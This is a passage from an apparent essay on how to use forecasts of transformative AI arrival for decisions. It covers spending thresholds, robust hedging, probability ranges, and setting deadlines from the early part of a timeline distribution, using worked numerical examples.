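Convergence Analysis also wants to find strategies that work across AI scenarios. Few policies suit both very short and very long timelines, however. It notes that TAI in two years might require immediate and drastic global action, while TAI in a century would leave plenty of time for research.

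Suppose a foundation can spend its money within three years or spread it over 15. The table gives invented scores, out of 100, for the good each policy does in three scenarios.

| Policy | TAI by 2030 | TAI from 2031 to 2045 | TAI after 2045 or never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spend fast | 80 | 40 | 10 |
| Spend slowly | 30 | 60 | 70 |

Spending fast is 50 points better if TAI arrives by 2030, but 20 points worse in the middle scenario and 60 points worse in the last. Let p be the chance of TAI by 2030. If all the remaining probability is on the middle scenario, spending fast has the higher average score when 50p is greater than 20(1 − p), or when p is above about 29%. If it is all on the last scenario, p has to be above about 55%.

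| Chance of TAI by 2030 | Better policy |
| --- | --- |
| Below 29% | Spend slowly |
| 29% to 55% | Depends on how the other two scenarios share the rest |
| Above 55% | Spend fast |

If one adviser says 5% and another says 25%, both should recommend spending slowly, so they don't need to resolve their disagreement. They would need to if the second said 60%. The average superforecaster and the average expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the probability of rapid progress by the end of 2030 below 29%. If that scenario counted as TAI by 2030, both would favour spending slowly, while the AI Futures Project's forecasters would probably favour spending fast. The foundation therefore needs to decide whether to believe the panel or the AI Futures Project, but it can ignore the difference between the average superforecaster and the average expert.

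Lempert and colleagues make a similar point about climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. One policy may beat another under every probability distribution that gives more weight to sensitivities above 3.5°C than to those below. People can then agree on the policy without agreeing on a distribution.

The foundation could also hedge by spending half the money quickly and half slowly. If hedging scores 60, 55 and 50 in the three scenarios, it is never more than 20 points behind the best policy, while spending it all quickly can be 60 points behind and spending it all slowly can be 50 points behind. A foundation with no idea of the odds would have good reason to hedge.

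But half-measures may work badly. If the hedge scores only 45, 40 and 30, it is still never more than 40 points behind, so someone who wants to minimize the largest possible shortfall would choose it. Yet whatever the probabilities are, one of the other two policies has a higher average score. The Effective Altruism Forum writer thought that AI governance might be like this. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might try to work with the current government at once, while someone who expects it in 30 years might build up expertise first. Doing some of each could be a poor choice whichever timeline is right. In such cases, looking for a robust plan doesn't remove the need to estimate probabilities, and even rough evidence about them is valuable.

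Lempert and colleagues accept that the usual method is probably better when there are few opportunities to hedge, or when science can set firm limits on the problem. Their own method also depends on judgment. For example, an analyst who leaves TAI by 2030 out of the table will conclude that spending slowly has no weakness.

### Ranges of probabilities

A forecaster who can't justify 30% may be able to justify "between 10% and 40%", which philosophers call an imprecise probability. The width of the range shows how weak the evidence is, which a single figure does not. A cautious planner can then follow the rule of adopting a policy only if it is better at every probability in the range. Under this rule, the foundation could choose slow spending if the range were 5% to 25%, but not if it were 10% to 40%.

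Researchers can also produce ranges without estimating how likely each storyline is, which nobody can do. Van Vuuren and colleagues gave the IPCC's storylines no probabilities, but used 750 runs of an energy model to estimate the probabilities of outcomes within each one. They reasoned that it is easier to judge how fast the economy will grow once the storyline has specified, for example, that globalisation proceeds rapidly. Across all the storylines, they estimated that the world would emit between 800 and 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon this century without climate policy.

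The invented tree for Qureshi's pathways can give a range in the same way. A forecaster who won't estimate the chance of a bottleneck in compute scaling can still put the probability of TAI by 2035 between 36% and 50%, if they trust the other inputs.

The main objection is that a range often gives no guidance when a decision is close, and the obvious cautious rule, which is to accept only bets that look good across the whole range, can lead to bad choices. Philosophers illustrate this with a pair of bets. One wins $15 if TAI arrives by 2035 and loses $10 if it doesn't, while the other wins $15 if it doesn't arrive by then and loses $10 if it does. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But someone who follows the rule and puts the chance of TAI by 2035 at 10% to 80% will reject both bets and miss that gain, because the first loses money on average at 10% and the second loses money on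 average at 80%.

They can avoid this mistake by considering the bets together, but real decisions often come one at a time, and nobody knows which will come next. They could also pick a number within the range whenever they have to act, as most people probably do, but then they are basing the decision on a single number. The ends of the range are also hard to justify, since a forecaster who can't say why the answer is 30% and not 35% may not be able to say why the range stops at 40%. Ranges are therefore better for reporting uncertainty than for making close decisions.

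### Which form suits which use

A qualitative report is best for people who want to learn about the debate, because they need to know which mechanisms could bring TAI, what could stop those mechanisms, and why informed people disagree. Qureshi intended her report mainly for these readers. A total probability from a model she did not trust would have added little, and it might have become the only thing many of them remembered. She could still have said roughly what she meant by "plausible", for example "at least 5%", without building a model.

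A planner needs numbers, but usually not precise ones. It is better to list the available policies first and work out the probability at which the choice between them changes, as with the foundation's 29% and 55%. Forecasters can then focus on whether the true probability is above or below that point. A written scenario is useful earlier, because it can suggest policies and failures that nobody had thought of.

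A bettor needs a precisely defined event and a single probability to compare with the odds on offer, so a detailed story is of little help. A range at least shows which bets to refuse, such as one at odds that imply 30% when the range is 10% to 40%.

Setting a deadline requires a distribution of dates, and especially its early part. Suppose a company wants to have safety measures ready before AI automates coding, and each year of being late would cost it nine times as much as each year of being early. The best deadline is then the date with a 10% chance that the milestone comes first:

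chance that the milestone comes first = cost of a year early / (cost of a year early + cost of a year late) = 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%

In Lifland's August forecast for AC, that date was June 2027, two and a half years before his median. A company that knew only the median would plan for January 2030 and accept a 50% chance of being late. Forecasters have made some of their worst mistakes about AI in the early part of the distribution, as they did with the International Mathematical Olympiad, so a company with a lot to lose should probably set its deadline somewhat earlier than the formula suggests.
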